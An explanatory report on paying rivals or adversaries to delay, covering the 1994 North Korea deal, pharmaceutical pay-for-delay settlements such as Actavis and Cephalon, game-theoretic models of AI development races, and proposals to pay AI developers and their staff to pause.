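Payers can make a distant reward easier to trust by giving up control of the money in advance. In 1994, the payers could have deposited enough for nine years of oil with a trustee, to be released as inspectors confirmed the freeze. At the $65 million a year that KEDO needed in 1998, this would have cost $585 million. The payers could also have offered more at the start if North Korea sent the 8,000 rods abroad immediately. North Korea might have refused, since the rods were its best security against default. But if it had accepted,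 it would have had far less plutonium within reach when the oil stopped.

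## Drug makers that pay rivals to delay a product

When a drug company pays a rival to postpone a product, the payment usually secures the delay, but patients and insurers then pay higher prices for longer. The rival cannot supply a country's pharmacies in secret, and the company can go to court if the rival launches early. North Korea, by contrast, could enrich uranium where no inspector would look, and no court could make the payers finish its reactors.

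### From patent challenge to settlement

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) explains how American law came to encourage such deals. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug can rely on the original maker's safety trials. To start selling before the patent expires, it must certify to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. The law treats this certification as an infringement, so the patent holder can sue before the generic maker has sold anything. If the patent holder sues within 45 days, the FDA usually has to withhold approval for 30 months while they litigate.

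A successful challenge opens the market to every generic maker, including those that spent nothing on the lawsuit. To encourage companies to go first, Congress promised the first challenger 180 days as the only independent generic on the market, which can be worth several hundred million dollars.

Many of these lawsuits end in a settlement. In most disputes the accused party pays the accuser, but a generic maker that has not sold anything owes no damages. Any payment goes from the patent holder to the challenger, so lawyers call it a "reverse payment". In 2006 Solvay, which made the testosterone gel AndroGel, settled with several challengers. The first, Actavis, agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, which was 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, and to pay two other companies a total of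 $72 million. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said the services had little value.

### How both companies gain

Suppose a patent holder earns 100 as the only seller, but it and a rival would earn 30 each if they competed. Competition would cost the patent holder 70 and bring the rival 30, so both are better off if the patent holder pays the rival between 30 and 70 to stay out of the market. With a payment of 50, for example, each ends up with 50 instead of 30.

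Together, the companies have 100 to share instead of 60. Under competition, lower prices would have saved buyers the other 40, and some people who could not afford the drug would have started buying it. Consumers therefore lose more than the 40 the companies gain.

This assumes the rival would certainly have entered the market. If it had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the payments that suit both companies would fall to between 15 and 35, ignoring legal costs.

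The drug maker and its rival could also settle without a payment. If the patent has ten years left and each side has an even chance of winning, they could agree to let the rival enter after five years. Both would expect to earn as much as from a trial, and consumers would get five years of lower prices for certain instead of an even chance of ten. A payment persuades the rival to accept a later entry date.

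### One payment that blocks everyone

In Sabratha, paying one militia may have made its position more attractive to others. Paying off a generic maker is less likely to attract more challengers, because the 180-day rule discourages them. *Pay-for-Delay* (2010), an FTC staff study, compares a settlement with the first challenger to a "cork in the bottle". The FDA generally cannot approve later generics until the first challenger has been on the market for 180 days. If that company has agreed to wait six years, the 180 days begin only after those six years.

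A later challenger may be able to overcome this by winning its own case, but it has less reason to try. It would get no exclusive period, it would face its own 30-month wait, and its victory would help its competitors too. Of the 66 settlements in the study that combined payment with delay, 51 were with a first challenger.

The payer's task is harder when several companies challenge the patent on the same day, as happened to Cephalon, the maker of Provigil, a drug for excessive sleepiness. The patent on Provigil's active ingredient had expired in 2001, and the remaining patent covered only the size of the particles. According to the FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2009), a consultant had told Cephalon that generic makers knew they could easily get round this patent. Four of them applied on 24 December 2002, the first day the FDA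 would accept applications. They shared the exclusive period, so Cephalon needed all four to agree to wait. The table shows what the FTC says Cephalon gave them.

| Date of settlement | Company | What Cephalon agreed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 December 2005 | Teva | Up to $125 million in royalties, and purchases of the active ingredient at a high price |
| 22 December 2005 | Ranbaxy | Up to $5 million for a licence, and purchases of the ingredient at a high price |
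| 9 January 2006 | Mylan | Product development deals that had paid at least $45 million by 2009 |
| 1 February 2006 | Barr and its partner Chemagis | $5 million for licences, at least $40 million for two development projects, ingredient purchases, and favourable terms in another patent case |

All four agreed to wait until April 2012. Barr and Chemagis were promised at least $20 million for a project that the parties had not yet chosen.

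Paying four rivals could easily have been too expensive. Suppose again that two competing sellers would earn 30 each and five would earn 5 each. Once three rivals have agreed to stay out, the fourth can earn 30 by launching. If all four demand 30, the patent holder has to pay 120, which is more than its monopoly profit.

Cephalon's settlements contained a clause that weakened this threat. Each company could launch its generic early if any other company did, so a rival that refused to settle would soon have to compete with the other three as well. In the example, that rival would earn 5 instead of 30, so the patent holder could pay off all four for a little over 20. It could afford up to 95, so the rivals might still bargain for more. Barr and Chemagis settled last and apparently got much less than Teva, which is consistent with the clause having worked. But the figure for Teva's royalties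 is a maximum, and the other benefits are hard to value.

The clause alone would not have been enough if new companies could have kept applying and asking for money. The exclusive period made that much less likely because it delayed every company that had not filed on the first day.

FDAnews' *Cephalon settles with FTC over pay to delay deals* puts the total payments at $300 million, compared with the FTC's earlier figure of more than $200 million. Fierce Pharma's *FTC scores hefty $1.2B settlement in Teva pay-for-delay case* reports that the FTC alleged the deals brought Cephalon $3.5 billion to $5.6 billion in extra profit. If the $300 million figure and the FTC's profit estimate are both right, the payments were only 5% to 9% of what Cephalon gained.

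The delay lasted almost exactly as long as agreed. Teva, which by then owned Cephalon, launched a generic version on 30 March 2012, and the trade publication Pink Sheet expected the other companies to follow in April. Cephalon had used the delay to make the generics less valuable. It raised Provigil's price by 28% in 2008 and told investors that further increases would encourage insurers to switch to Nuvigil, its newer drug. Such switching would leave fewer Provigil prescriptions for the generic makers to take over in 2012.

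### How much do consumers lose?

The FTC estimated in a 2010 study that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year. Its staff examined 218 final settlements from fiscal years 2004 to 2009 and compared the time between signing and generic entry in deals with and without payment. The average delay, weighted by the drugs' sales, was nearly 17 months longer when the patent holder paid.

The staff then estimated how much spending was affected. Brand-name drugs with about $90 billion in annual sales faced patent challenges. The staff assumed that companies would settle disputes over 15% of those sales each year and that 24% of the settlements would include payment and delay, which gives $3.2 billion in affected sales. About a year after generics arrive, they typically cost 85% less than the original drug and fill 90% of prescriptions, so buyers save about 77%. Multiplying $3.2 billion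 by 77% and by 1.42 years gives $3.5 billion. The study also reported how much the result changes under other assumptions.

| Estimate | Share of challenged sales settled each year | Extra delay | Annual cost to consumers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7% | 0.5 years | $0.6 billion |
| Best | 15% | 1.42 years | $3.5 billion |
| High | 18% | 2.5 years | $7.5 billion |

The 17-month difference is the weakest part of the calculation because payments were not randomly assigned to drugs the way they were to villages in the Ugandan study. Patents in the paid group may have been stronger or had longer to run, and either would lead to later entry even without a payment. According to the study, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but that does not rule out these explanations.

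A ban on payments might also discourage some challenges, because the prospect of a payment is one reason to bring them. The FTC acknowledged this in a note but expected the effect to be very small, since only about a quarter of settlements included a payment. But first challengers, whose decisions matter most, received most of the payments, so they may have thought their own chances of a payment were higher.

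The FTC was also campaigning for a ban when it published the figures. Noonan (2010), a patent lawyer, said the study's full title, which refers to "pay-offs" that "cost consumers billions", made the agency's position clear. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of proposed laws for Congress, produced much smaller figures. It estimated that one proposed law would reduce the federal deficit by $2.67 billion over ten years, a figure the FTC cited, and a later estimate was almost $5 billion. These estimates leave out savings to private insurers and patients, so they do not contradict the FTC's $35 billion over ten years. But federal programmes pay for a large share of American prescriptions, so the gap suggests that the budget office expected smaller savings from a ban than the FTC did.

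### The Actavis ruling

Before 2013, several American appeals courts allowed these payments as long as the rival stayed out no longer than the patent lasted. In the AndroGel case, *Actavis*, the Supreme Court rejected that rule by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the patent might be invalid, so what a valid patent would allow was not enough to justify the payment.

The Court gave the example of a patent with ten years left that brings in an extra $50 million a year. If the patent holder loses in court, most of that $500 million goes to consumers through lower prices. If it pays the challenger to give up, the two companies share the money instead.

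The majority also thought that judges could usually decide such cases without ruling on the patent, because a large, unexplained payment suggests that the patent holder has serious doubts about it. But a large payment may only mean that the drug is very profitable. In the Court's example, a company with a 95% chance of winning would still pay up to $25 million to remove the remaining risk. The Court recognized this objection and answered that paying to avoid even a small risk of competition harms consumers.

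Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, argued that a patent is a legal right to exclude competitors. Solvay had paid its rivals to respect that right and had let them into the market five years early. If the patent was valid, the deal gave Solvay no power it did not already have. He also warned that the decision would discourage companies from settling.

The main disagreement is over how to treat a patent that no court has tested. Roberts would presume it is valid until someone proves otherwise, whereas the majority treated the chance that a court would invalidate it as something consumers could lose. The FTC's figures weaken Roberts's warning about settlements, since 152 of the 218 settlements in its study did not combine payment with delay.

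The Court declined the FTC's request to presume the payments unlawful. Judges must instead weigh each one under the "rule of reason", which considers its size and any legitimate explanation for it. For example, a patent holder may pay roughly what it saves in legal costs or a fair price for real services.

In 2015 Cephalon and Teva agreed to pay $1.2 billion to compensate buyers of Provigil. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* calls this its first settlement of such a case since *Actavis*. The companies also agreed not to use one of the most common forms of the deal again. But even if Cephalon's extra profit was at the bottom of the FTC's range, $2 billion of it would have remained after this payment and the $300 million for its rivals, before other legal costs.

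### European law

European courts have been stricter. In 2013 the European Commission fined the Danish company Lundbeck and several generic makers for delaying copies of the antidepressant citalopram, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2021. The Court treated the deals as restrictions "by object", so the Commission did not have to prove that generics would have arrived sooner without them.

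The French company Servier made similar deals over the heart drug perindopril. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice rules on the existence of agreements* (2024), the patent on the active ingredient had expired, but Servier held a newer one on how to make it. It paid several challengers to stay out of the market and stop disputing that patent. The European Commission fined Servier more than €330 million and the generic makers about €97 million. In 2024 the Court upheld the findings against most of the companies. It also ruled for the Commission on two of Servier's three agreements with another company, Krka, and sent the third back to a lower court. According to Foo's *Drugmaker Servier loses EU court fight over pay-for-delay deals*, the industry had argued that such deals avoid long, expensive lawsuits.

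Europe has no equivalent of the 180-day exclusive period, which may help explain why Servier settled with so many challengers. Apotex, a challenger that Servier had not paid, persuaded an English court to strike down the patent in 2007.

Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* reports that Cephalon also lost in Europe, where in October 2025 the Court upheld fines of €60.5 million on Cephalon and Teva over their settlement there. Teva had received a contract to distribute the drug in Britain, other business, and €5.5 million for avoided legal costs. The Court accepted that it was right to ask whether the companies would have made the same commercial deals if Teva had not promised to stay out of the market. That test makes it difficult to disguise a payment as ordinary business.

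### How common the deals are

The number of American deals has risen and fallen with court rulings. The FTC received no settlements that combined payment with delay in fiscal year 2004, when it was challenging them successfully. After an appeals court ruled against it in 2005, the number rose to 14 in 2006 and 19 in 2009. The National Law Review reported 28 potential cases among 156 settlements in 2011. There were 40 in 2012, according to PYMNTS's *2012 pay for delay pharma deals cost consumers billions says FTC report*. By the FTC's count, the number had fallen to 14 by 2015, two years after *Actavis*.

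The form of payment also changed. In nearly half of the 2012 deals, the patent holder promised not to sell its own unbranded version to compete with the challenger's. Such a promise can be worth a great deal to the challenger even if the patent holder pays it no money.

The newest annual count on the FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* web page is for fiscal year 2017. *Actavis* still governs these cases in the United States. One appeals court upheld the FTC's ruling against the generic maker Impax in 2021, while another rejected a case over the blood-pressure drug Bystolic in 2024 because the buyers had not plausibly shown that the payments were unjustified.

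### Why the payments work and the law distrusts them

Drug companies can reliably pay rivals to delay a product because most of the usual causes of failure are absent. The patent holder knows which rivals are about to enter the market, since each has to apply for approval, and Cephalon's four rivals were all preparing to launch. A breach is almost certain to be detected, so a rival needs little more than it would have earned by competing. Payments spread over several years, like Solvay's to Actavis, give the rival another reason to wait. If it launches anyway, the patent holder can stop paying and sue for both infringement and breach of contract.

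The legal barrier matters most when the main danger is that other companies will take the payee's place. It keeps them out, so the payer loses little of the delay it bought. Servier's experience shows that a company may try to buy delay even when the first challenger gets no exclusive period, but that a single unpaid rival can end that delay.

The legal objection is that Cephalon was paying to avoid competition, and the people who would have benefited from that competition had no part in the deal. Vittel, by contrast, was paying to prevent harm to itself when nitrate threatened its spring. Courts therefore ask what the payment was for, and the same question could arise if one AI developer paid another to postpone a release. They are less suspicious of a settlement that only sets an entry date, because a challenger that receives nothing else has a strong incentive to press for an early date.

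## What models of technology races say about paying competitors to wait

Cephalon could pay its rivals to delay because it knew who they were and approval rules kept others out. Developers racing to build a new technology often don't know who is ahead or who might join. Game theorists have modeled such races. Few of their models include a payment for waiting, but most show what a developer would lose by waiting, and so roughly how much payment it would ask for.

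### A race in which caution costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the basic model of a technology race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each developer has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. "Enmity", e, measures how bad a rival's victory is relative to a disaster, so at e = 0.4 it is 40% as bad.

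Suppose all the developers know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing less than s − D. It would then earn at most s − D, compared with (1 − e)s if it lost. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ D/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this condition. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

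This suggests paying the runner-up to leave. If four developers have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbours is 0.2, so with e = 1 the average risk is 80%. Without the runner-up, the average lead doubles and the risk falls to 60%. Paying either of the two developers at the back to leave doesn't reduce the risk, because the leader was not worried about them. Paying the leader to leave doesn't reduce it on average either, because the next two developers are typically just as close together.

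The runner-up should also accept a small payment in this version, since it knows it will lose. A real developer that thinks it might win would ask for much more. Publishing a ranking might lower the amount it asks for, but Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race can become more dangerous when developers know their positions.

### Making it less costly to lose

The leader can also afford more safety if e falls. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which developers promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this to the race model. If the winner donates a share t of the prize, and developers consider a donation f times as bad as a disaster, the clause replaces e with

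e(1 − t)/(1 − tf)

With a lead of 0.2 and f = 0.4, a promise to donate half the prize reduces effective enmity from e = 1 to 0.625 and raises safety from 20% to 32%. The winner gives away half the prize but is more likely to avoid a disaster, so its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The loser's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.10. Donating 87% of the prize would produce full safety and raise the winner's payoff to 0.65.

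This clause pays nobody to wait, but it gives each developer less reason to hurry. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) offers some support for reducing the stakes, because it finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

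Developers that do not sign the clause would still benefit from it, so Bova and colleagues propose that it take effect only if every competitor signs. A developer that wins such a large prize might also be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to collect the donation.

### Paying a laggard with technology

A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to model a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the main condition is that the two are not too close in capability, so that the leader has an incentive to share.

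This makes sense if the laggard compares what it receives with its expected winnings from staying in the race. If the prize is worth 100, a laggard with a 10% chance of winning gives up 10 on average by leaving, while an equal rival with a 50% chance gives up 50. An equal rival could also use the shared discoveries to overtake the leader.

Knowledge is a risky form of payment because the leader cannot take it back. It may also help the laggard build the technology it promised to give up, so that the laggard gains more by breaking its promise. If the leader shares the knowledge a little at a time, as Schelling's advice on instalments suggests, a laggard that breaks its promise at least loses the remaining instalments.

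Some laggards would hold back without being paid. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Paying it to wait would therefore add no restraint, and paying it with technology might help it catch up.

### Subsidies, rewards and punishments

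Governments and cloud companies could influence a race through the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Raising the price of computing power makes identical developers safer only if increasing their spending on safety and performance in the same proportion would make disaster more likely. Suppose 1% more computing power for safety raises the odds of avoiding disaster by a%, 1% more computing power for performance raises performance by b%, and 1% more performance lowers those odds by c%. Higher prices then improve safety if and only if bc > a. If a = b = 0.5 and c = 1.5, doubling both kinds of spending lowers the odds of avoiding disaster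 by 16%, so higher prices make disaster less likely. If c is 0.5 instead, doubling both raises the odds by 19%, so higher prices make disaster more likely.

In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster as unlikely as the payer wants, because the other developers then have almost no chance of winning and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may only speed up the race. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety. The model does not let developers enter or leave the race, so it cannot show whether a subsidised winner would attract new rivals.

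Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, ask whether developers could instead reward or punish each other. They start from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and more expensive, while unsafe development may cause a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy pays better. If unsafe development is v times as fast and the prize is large, developers choose it against the common interest when the probability of a setback is between

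1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v)

For v = 1.5, this range is 33% to 78%. Above it, developers choose safety without any incentive, so a reward would not change their behavior. Below it, unsafe development is better for everyone in the model, and punishing it would only slow innovation. Within the range, safety prevails if safe developers can stop an unsafe rival completely, even though doing so also slows them down. Rewards avoid the danger of over-regulation and, in several scenarios, make development both safe and faster.

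The rewards are things like staff and shared knowledge, which speed up the developer that receives them, so they are the wrong tool for a payer that wants delay. The setback in this model harms only the unsafe developer. If a disaster would also harm the public, the case for intervening begins at a risk lower than 33%.

### When a leader pauses without payment

The leader in a race might slow down out of self-interest. Several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, at a speed between 0 and 1, and can change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed k, which is less than 1. There is no danger until one firm's capability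 exceeds the level that safety research has reached. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at the lower rate β.

Let h be the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as the changing danger they face when both race. The outcome depends on how h compares with two limits:

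(1 − k)(α − β) and (1 − k)α

The first limit is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of keeping to the speed of safety research. If h is below this limit, each firm would rather race, so restraint cannot last. The second limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If h is above this limit, a firm gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down, so constant racing by both firms is not stable. Between the limits, racing and restraint are both possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

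Under restraint, a leader whose technology is level with safety research advances only as fast as that research, while its rival races to catch up. Once the rival has caught up, both keep to the safe speed. The leader gives up its advantage without payment because a disaster would destroy its own profits, and because its rival will have the same reason for caution after catching up. If safety research is too far behind, however, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

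The table uses α = 2, β = 1, k = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per period, all taken from Fudenberg and Koh's examples. It shows the present value of a firm's future profits when both firms start level with safety research and earn profits at a rate of 1 per period.

| Danger of racing, h | Value if both race | Value if both hold back | Outcome without payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Both race |
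| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Either is possible |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Both can hold back; constant racing is unstable |

The model doesn't include payments, but these figures imply how large they would need to be. At h = 0.3, a payer would have to add about 9% to each firm's profit for as long as the firm held back, and stop paying as soon as it raced. An outside payer might find that worthwhile, because h reflects only the danger to the firms' profits and the public could lose far more.

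At h = 0.9, the firms need confidence in each other more than they need money. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it waits when its rival will never slow down, and 0.345 if it races immediately. A payment worth about 1.5% of its future profits would cover the loss. At h = 1.2, a payment might produce little or no restraint that wouldn't have happened anyway.

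The payer could also fund safety research. If the danger is constant whenever a firm is above the safe level, research that raises k from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first limit from 0.5 to 0.2 and the second from 1.0 to 0.4. Firms facing h = 0.3 could then hold back without payment, although they might still race if each expected the other to.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival releases a product, the rival can race in secret and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint therefore fails when detection takes too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could speed up detection. This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information can be dangerous, because that finding concerns information about who is ahead, not about whether a rival is keeping to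 the safe speed.

### How people raced in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simpler race on 338 people recruited online. They played in pairs, and in each round each player chose "Safe", which moved them one step forward, or "Unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. From the sixth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

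Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

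This may be partly because, under the game's rules, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice creates only a 10% chance of losing everything, and it raises expected earnings from 59 points to 99.

Players were also more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, this raised the odds by about 80% for a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe. When both had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The effect of a lead barely passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it failed that test without an adjustment for first-round choices. It also seems to disappear or reverse after a player's own Unsafe choice, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's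 title suggests.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models, which followed more extreme strategies than people did. Neither experiment shows how a company with a board and investors would behave. But if developers copy each other's risk-taking, paying one to be careful could make its rival more careful too. A developer paid only to wait would fall behind, and might cut corners to catch up once the payments stopped.

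### What one developer's restraint is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one developer can achieve by slowing down alone. In the model, three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A larger share brings forward the date when a developer's AI surpasses human experts, which improves the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of all three.

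Gan's baseline uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that they spend half their computing power on this research. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, extend the 18 months to 69 and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

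If only one developer slows to 0.06%, the other two reduce their spending from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the common rule would achieve. The drop is smaller because two of the three developers are still racing. Replacement is not the cause, since the rivals slow down slightly instead of speeding up.

Halving the prize's share of the industry's total value, from 50% to 25%, reduces the risk caused by racing to 49%, which supports the reasoning behind a windfall clause. Gan also finds that developers would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares only some discoveries and keeps its lead.

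The payoff formula in Gan's model implies a price for restraint, though Gan does not calculate it. In this example, each developer is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another 300. The table gives approximate expected values in today's money. "Holding back" means spending 0.06%, and the third row assumes that the remaining developer spends 50%.

| Developers holding back | Value of each that holds back | Value of each that races | Chance of catastrophe |
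| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 48 | 75% |
| One | 38 | 101 | 57% |
| Two | 54 | 224 | 40% |
| All three | 159 | – | 6% |

A developer that holds back alone loses 10, while its two rivals gain 53 each. The rivals could easily compensate it, but each would prefer the other to pay, and all three would rather race than be the one that holds back. Once two are holding back, the third loses 65 by joining them. Its restraint is worth 210 to the other two combined, so it can demand far more than it loses.

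These figures are all illustrative, because Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario and chooses the strength of competition to fit the assumption that developers spend half their computing power on the race. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to 4%, so a payer has much less to gain. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model would lead developers to spend that much.

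### The last developer to sign

The same hold-out problem can make an outside payer spend far more than the prize is worth. If four equal developers are racing for a prize of 100, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, so the first would leave for 25. The remaining three then have a one-in-three chance each, and the payment needed to get the next one to leave rises with every departure.

| Developers still racing | Price of the next departure | Total paid |
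| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 33 | 58 |
| 2 | 50 | 108 |
| 1 | 100 | 208 |

Even 208 may be too low, because developers who foresee this sequence will all want to sign last. A payer worried only about competition could stop paying at 108, since the last developer has nobody to race against. But if the technology itself is dangerous, spending 108 may reduce the danger very little unless the last developer also stops.

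The payer can do better with an offer valid only if all four accept, like Bova and colleagues' version of the windfall clause. A developer that refuses then returns to a four-way race worth 25 instead of winning 100 unopposed. All four should therefore accept 25, for a total of 100. But they must believe that the payer will withdraw the offer if one refuses. Otherwise, if stopping the race is worth 300 to the payer and three developers have accepted 25 each, the fourth might hold out for as much as 225.

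Both deals also assume that nobody else can join the race. In the original race, a fifth developer would have had a one-in-five chance of winning, worth 20. Once the other four have been paid to stop, it can win the whole 100, so it could demand 100 to stay out. That would raise the payer's total to 308 if the payer bought out the developers one at a time, or to 200 if it made a joint offer. Another newcomer could then make the same demand.

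A clause like Cephalon's, which let each company launch if any other did, would make entry less attractive. If all four developers could resume as soon as a fifth entered, the newcomer's expected payoff would fall back to 20. If entry cost 30, the clause would keep out a newcomer that would otherwise enter. If entry cost only 10, the newcomer would enter anyway, and the payer would face five racing developers instead of four.

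In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with three racing developers and 53% with two. Buying one out therefore lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but if an equal newcomer replaces it, the risk returns to 75%.

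## Proposals to pay AI developers and their staff to wait

No government, company or charity appears to have paid an AI developer to delay a model, and detailed plans for doing so are hard to find. Most proposals come from online discussions among people worried about the risks of AI. The proposals include buying whole companies, paying researchers to stop, and protecting staff from losses they might face in a pause.

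### Buying companies and closing them

Some effective altruists have discussed buying most of the West's advanced AI projects and shutting them down, and one of them wondered whether $1 trillion would be enough. By late 2026, that would not have bought even OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November, and Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites an earlier report that it was seeking a valuation near $2 trillion. Buying both companies would still leave Google's and Meta's AI projects running.

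Anthropic's founders would also have to agree. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that the founders hold carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust chooses the majority of the board, so someone who bought every other share could still lose a vote. Former staff could also resume the work elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

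In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised, without asking for payment, to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise has not stopped it from competing with Anthropic. OpenAI might find the promise easier to keep if it received a share of the other project's profits, since its investors would otherwise lose a great deal.

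### Paying researchers and protecting staff

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, an online post, suggests paying the 1,000 most respected AI researchers $1 million each, about $1 billion in total, to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Anyone who solved it would get another $100 million. The main aim was to convince researchers that the problem is hard, but the plan would also take them away from making AI more capable.

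Commenters pointed out that employers would object and that most contracts don't let staff take three months off. One suggested spreading the leave over two years, so only an eighth of the researchers would be away at once. That would anger employers less but barely slow development. Another commenter estimated that there were well over 10,000 comparable researchers, and paying all of them would cost at least $10 billion a quarter.

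A payer could not easily hold researchers to a longer promise. Many of them work in California, where courts generally do not enforce contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession, so the payer would have to rely on rental.

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* considers the risk that, if a company pauses, its most skilled staff will rebel or join a rival, taking their knowledge with them. The post recommends giving staff early warning, other projects, and even several years of paid leave. A commenter adds that companies should pay staff mainly in cash, because shares in a company that stops advancing may lose much of their value. Companies could also buy back shares that staff already own.

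Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If they owned 10% of a company worth $2 trillion and a pause cut its value by a tenth, they would together lose $20 billion, or nearly $4 million each on average. Buying all their shares beforehand would cost $200 billion. Anthropic is now public, so staff can protect themselves more cheaply by selling some of their shares once any restrictions on sales end.

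Paying staff to stay idle is worthwhile because it limits one form of replacement, but another commenter doubts that it would work for long. High salaries attract newcomers to the field, and AI systems are taking over some of the research, so a rival may need fewer of the idle staff.

### Compensation, purchases and insurance

Governments could also compensate developers directly, promise to buy a delayed model later, or insure them against the cost of waiting. Nobody seems to have worked out any of these ideas in detail for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for American law, none of which involves compensation.

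Insurance would be difficult because the developer decides when to delay and could claim for a model that simply wasn't ready. A purchase commitment would be more practical. A government could agree to buy access to a model if its developer waited until a certain date and the model then passed safety tests. The government would pay only after inspection, as the charity in Uganda did.

It could also buy the computing time a developer would have used for training and give it to safety researchers. That would address an obstacle to pausing, because developers have promised to pay for computing years in advance. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Common Dreams, citing an earlier and lower total, reports that about 80% of the commitments were non-cancellable.

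### What a three-month delay might cost

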